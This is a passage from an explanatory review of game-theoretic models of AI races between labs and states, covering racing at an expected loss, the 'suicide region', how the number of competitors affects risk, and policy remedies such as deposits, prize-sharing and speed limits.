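Carl Shulman objected to Aschenbrenner's early model on the grounds that rival countries spend money on creating danger, as well as spending too little on safety. A planner for the whole world would own no nuclear weapons, since there would be nobody to deter. States have built thousands of them because they fear each other, and a rich state can fear defeat as much as a poor one. Conflict and competition could therefore keep risk high however rich societies become.

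Aschenbrenner's draft presents the planner's path only as an ideal, so it does not explain why rivals would stop taking risks. He doubts that governments will agree to stop. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him in 2024 calling the hope for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful."

### Racing at an expected loss

In 2016, Shulman, Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom published an early model of an AI race in which teams could improve their chances of winning by taking less care. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk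 of a catastrophe that would harm every firm. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to lose by it. To see how this can happen, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 100. With two equal firms, each expects 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5. With five, each expects 0.7 × 20 − 30 = −16. A firm that quits still faces the danger from the others and expects −30, so it stays in. A planner acting for all five firms would expect 70 − 150 = −80 from building AGI and would not build it. (In the full model, the risk also depends on the firms' choices.)

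According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds all firms reduces the pressure on each to cut corners.

### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rival states, each able to deploy AGI at a cost I. After τ years of safety research, deployment goes well with probability

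π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ measures how quickly the research makes AGI safer. If deployment goes well, the state that deployed first wins a prize V and its rival gets nothing. If it goes badly, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

A state that expects its rival to deploy at any moment chooses between these two payoffs. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so that loss cancels out and the state deploys if V is above I/π. The table shows how large the prize must be to justify deployment when the cost is 1 and the chance of success is 80 percent.

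| Reason for deploying | Prize needed, D = 10 | Prize needed, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the rival from winning | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| To make an expected profit | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| To benefit both states together | 6.25 | 51.25 |

When the prize is large enough to start a race but too small to give the winner an expected profit, the states are in what Tan calls the "suicide region." A worse catastrophe makes this region larger without making either state more cautious. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

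The cancellation depends on each state believing its rival is about to deploy. Suppose the prize is 3 and D is 10. Deploying first is worth −0.6 and coming second is worth −2, but if neither state deploys, both get 0. A state that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. A larger D strengthens the case for restraint, since at D = 100 deploying first is worth −18.6.

Tan contrasts the paper's result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. According to Tan, the results differ because the RAND model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's model describes a race already under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the claim that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to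 race. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether each side can convince the other that it will wait.

A state that is confident in its own safety work is less willing to wait. If it believes that its AGI has an 80 percent chance of going well and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, then with D at 10 it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. A minor AI disaster could therefore speed up the race if it convinced both states that the danger was greater.

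### How much of the danger comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the public-good problem from the contest for a prize. In its model, three AI labs choose how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, but each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. Finishing sooner also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

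| What each lab takes into account | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A third of its hazard, and the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| All of its hazard, and the prize | 37 months | 33% |
| A third of its hazard, but no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| All of its hazard, but no prize | 69 months | 6% |

The last row is also what the labs would choose if they set one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff. Either problem alone does much less damage than both together, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders in which one could remove the problems, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk. The 75 percent risk is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs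 race at the assumed speed. The table therefore shows what could produce such a race but doesn't measure how dangerous the real one is.

The model also suggests that greater wealth would make a race less dangerous if it raised the value that a lab keeps without winning, relative to the prize. If that value tripled and the prize stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If both doubled, the labs would race just as hard. The fall in risk that the planner models predict may therefore not happen if the prize grows as fast as everything else.

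### Whether more competitors make it worse

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and the least restricted version alone determines the risk for everyone. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one has a lower chance of winning but makes no one safer, so they all end up equally reckless.

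More players can then reduce the danger, because they add no risk of their own and make a slightly stronger technology less likely to decide who wins. The gain from loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten. The danger is greatest with two players only if the most reckless player values winning less than avoiding catastrophe. If that player values winning more, Polborn's formula implies that three players are more dangerous than two.

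The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends on whether each lab adds its own danger or the most dangerous system determines the risk for all. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also slow deployment, because firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### What would change the incentives

A state in Tan's model would behave like the planner if it alone had to pay 2D, the combined loss of both states, whenever its AGI caused a catastrophe. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the state would have to deposit the money beforehand. At US values, a life is worth about 116 years of income, so the deposit would exceed 230 years of the country's GDP. A smaller deposit would still make the state more cautious, and the state might be able to afford the full amount for disasters that people survive.

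The size of the deposit also depends on when the state loses it. In Tan's formula, the state loses it only if the AGI is misaligned, but the paper's text describes a state forfeiting it for any deployment without a safety certificate. Under the text's rule, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D would be enough, provided the certificate is reliable. With D at 10 and an 80 percent chance of success, the deposit would be 4 instead of 20.

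The states could also agree to share the prize. In the same example, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of it would remove the incentive to deploy earlier than the planner would. The necessary share approaches half as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Inspections would help while both states were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time. But a state that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first, so Tan recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

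For companies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slower and a cautious public AI project can all help in some circumstances. Taxing or restricting firms' resources is less reliable. It lowers the risk when there are many firms, but when there are few, extra resources make AGI safer because firms spend enough of them on safety.

Some research finds that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. Publishing every advance immediately would in theory work as well as a common rule, since no lab could get ahead, but real labs publish late and keep some research private.

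Rules that only require safety work don't remove the reward for speed. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race.

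A limit on speed would need to last a long time. The common rule that lowers the risk to 6 percent extends development from 18 months to 69 months. If the labs can delay by at most a year, perhaps because a foreign rival would otherwise overtake them, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.
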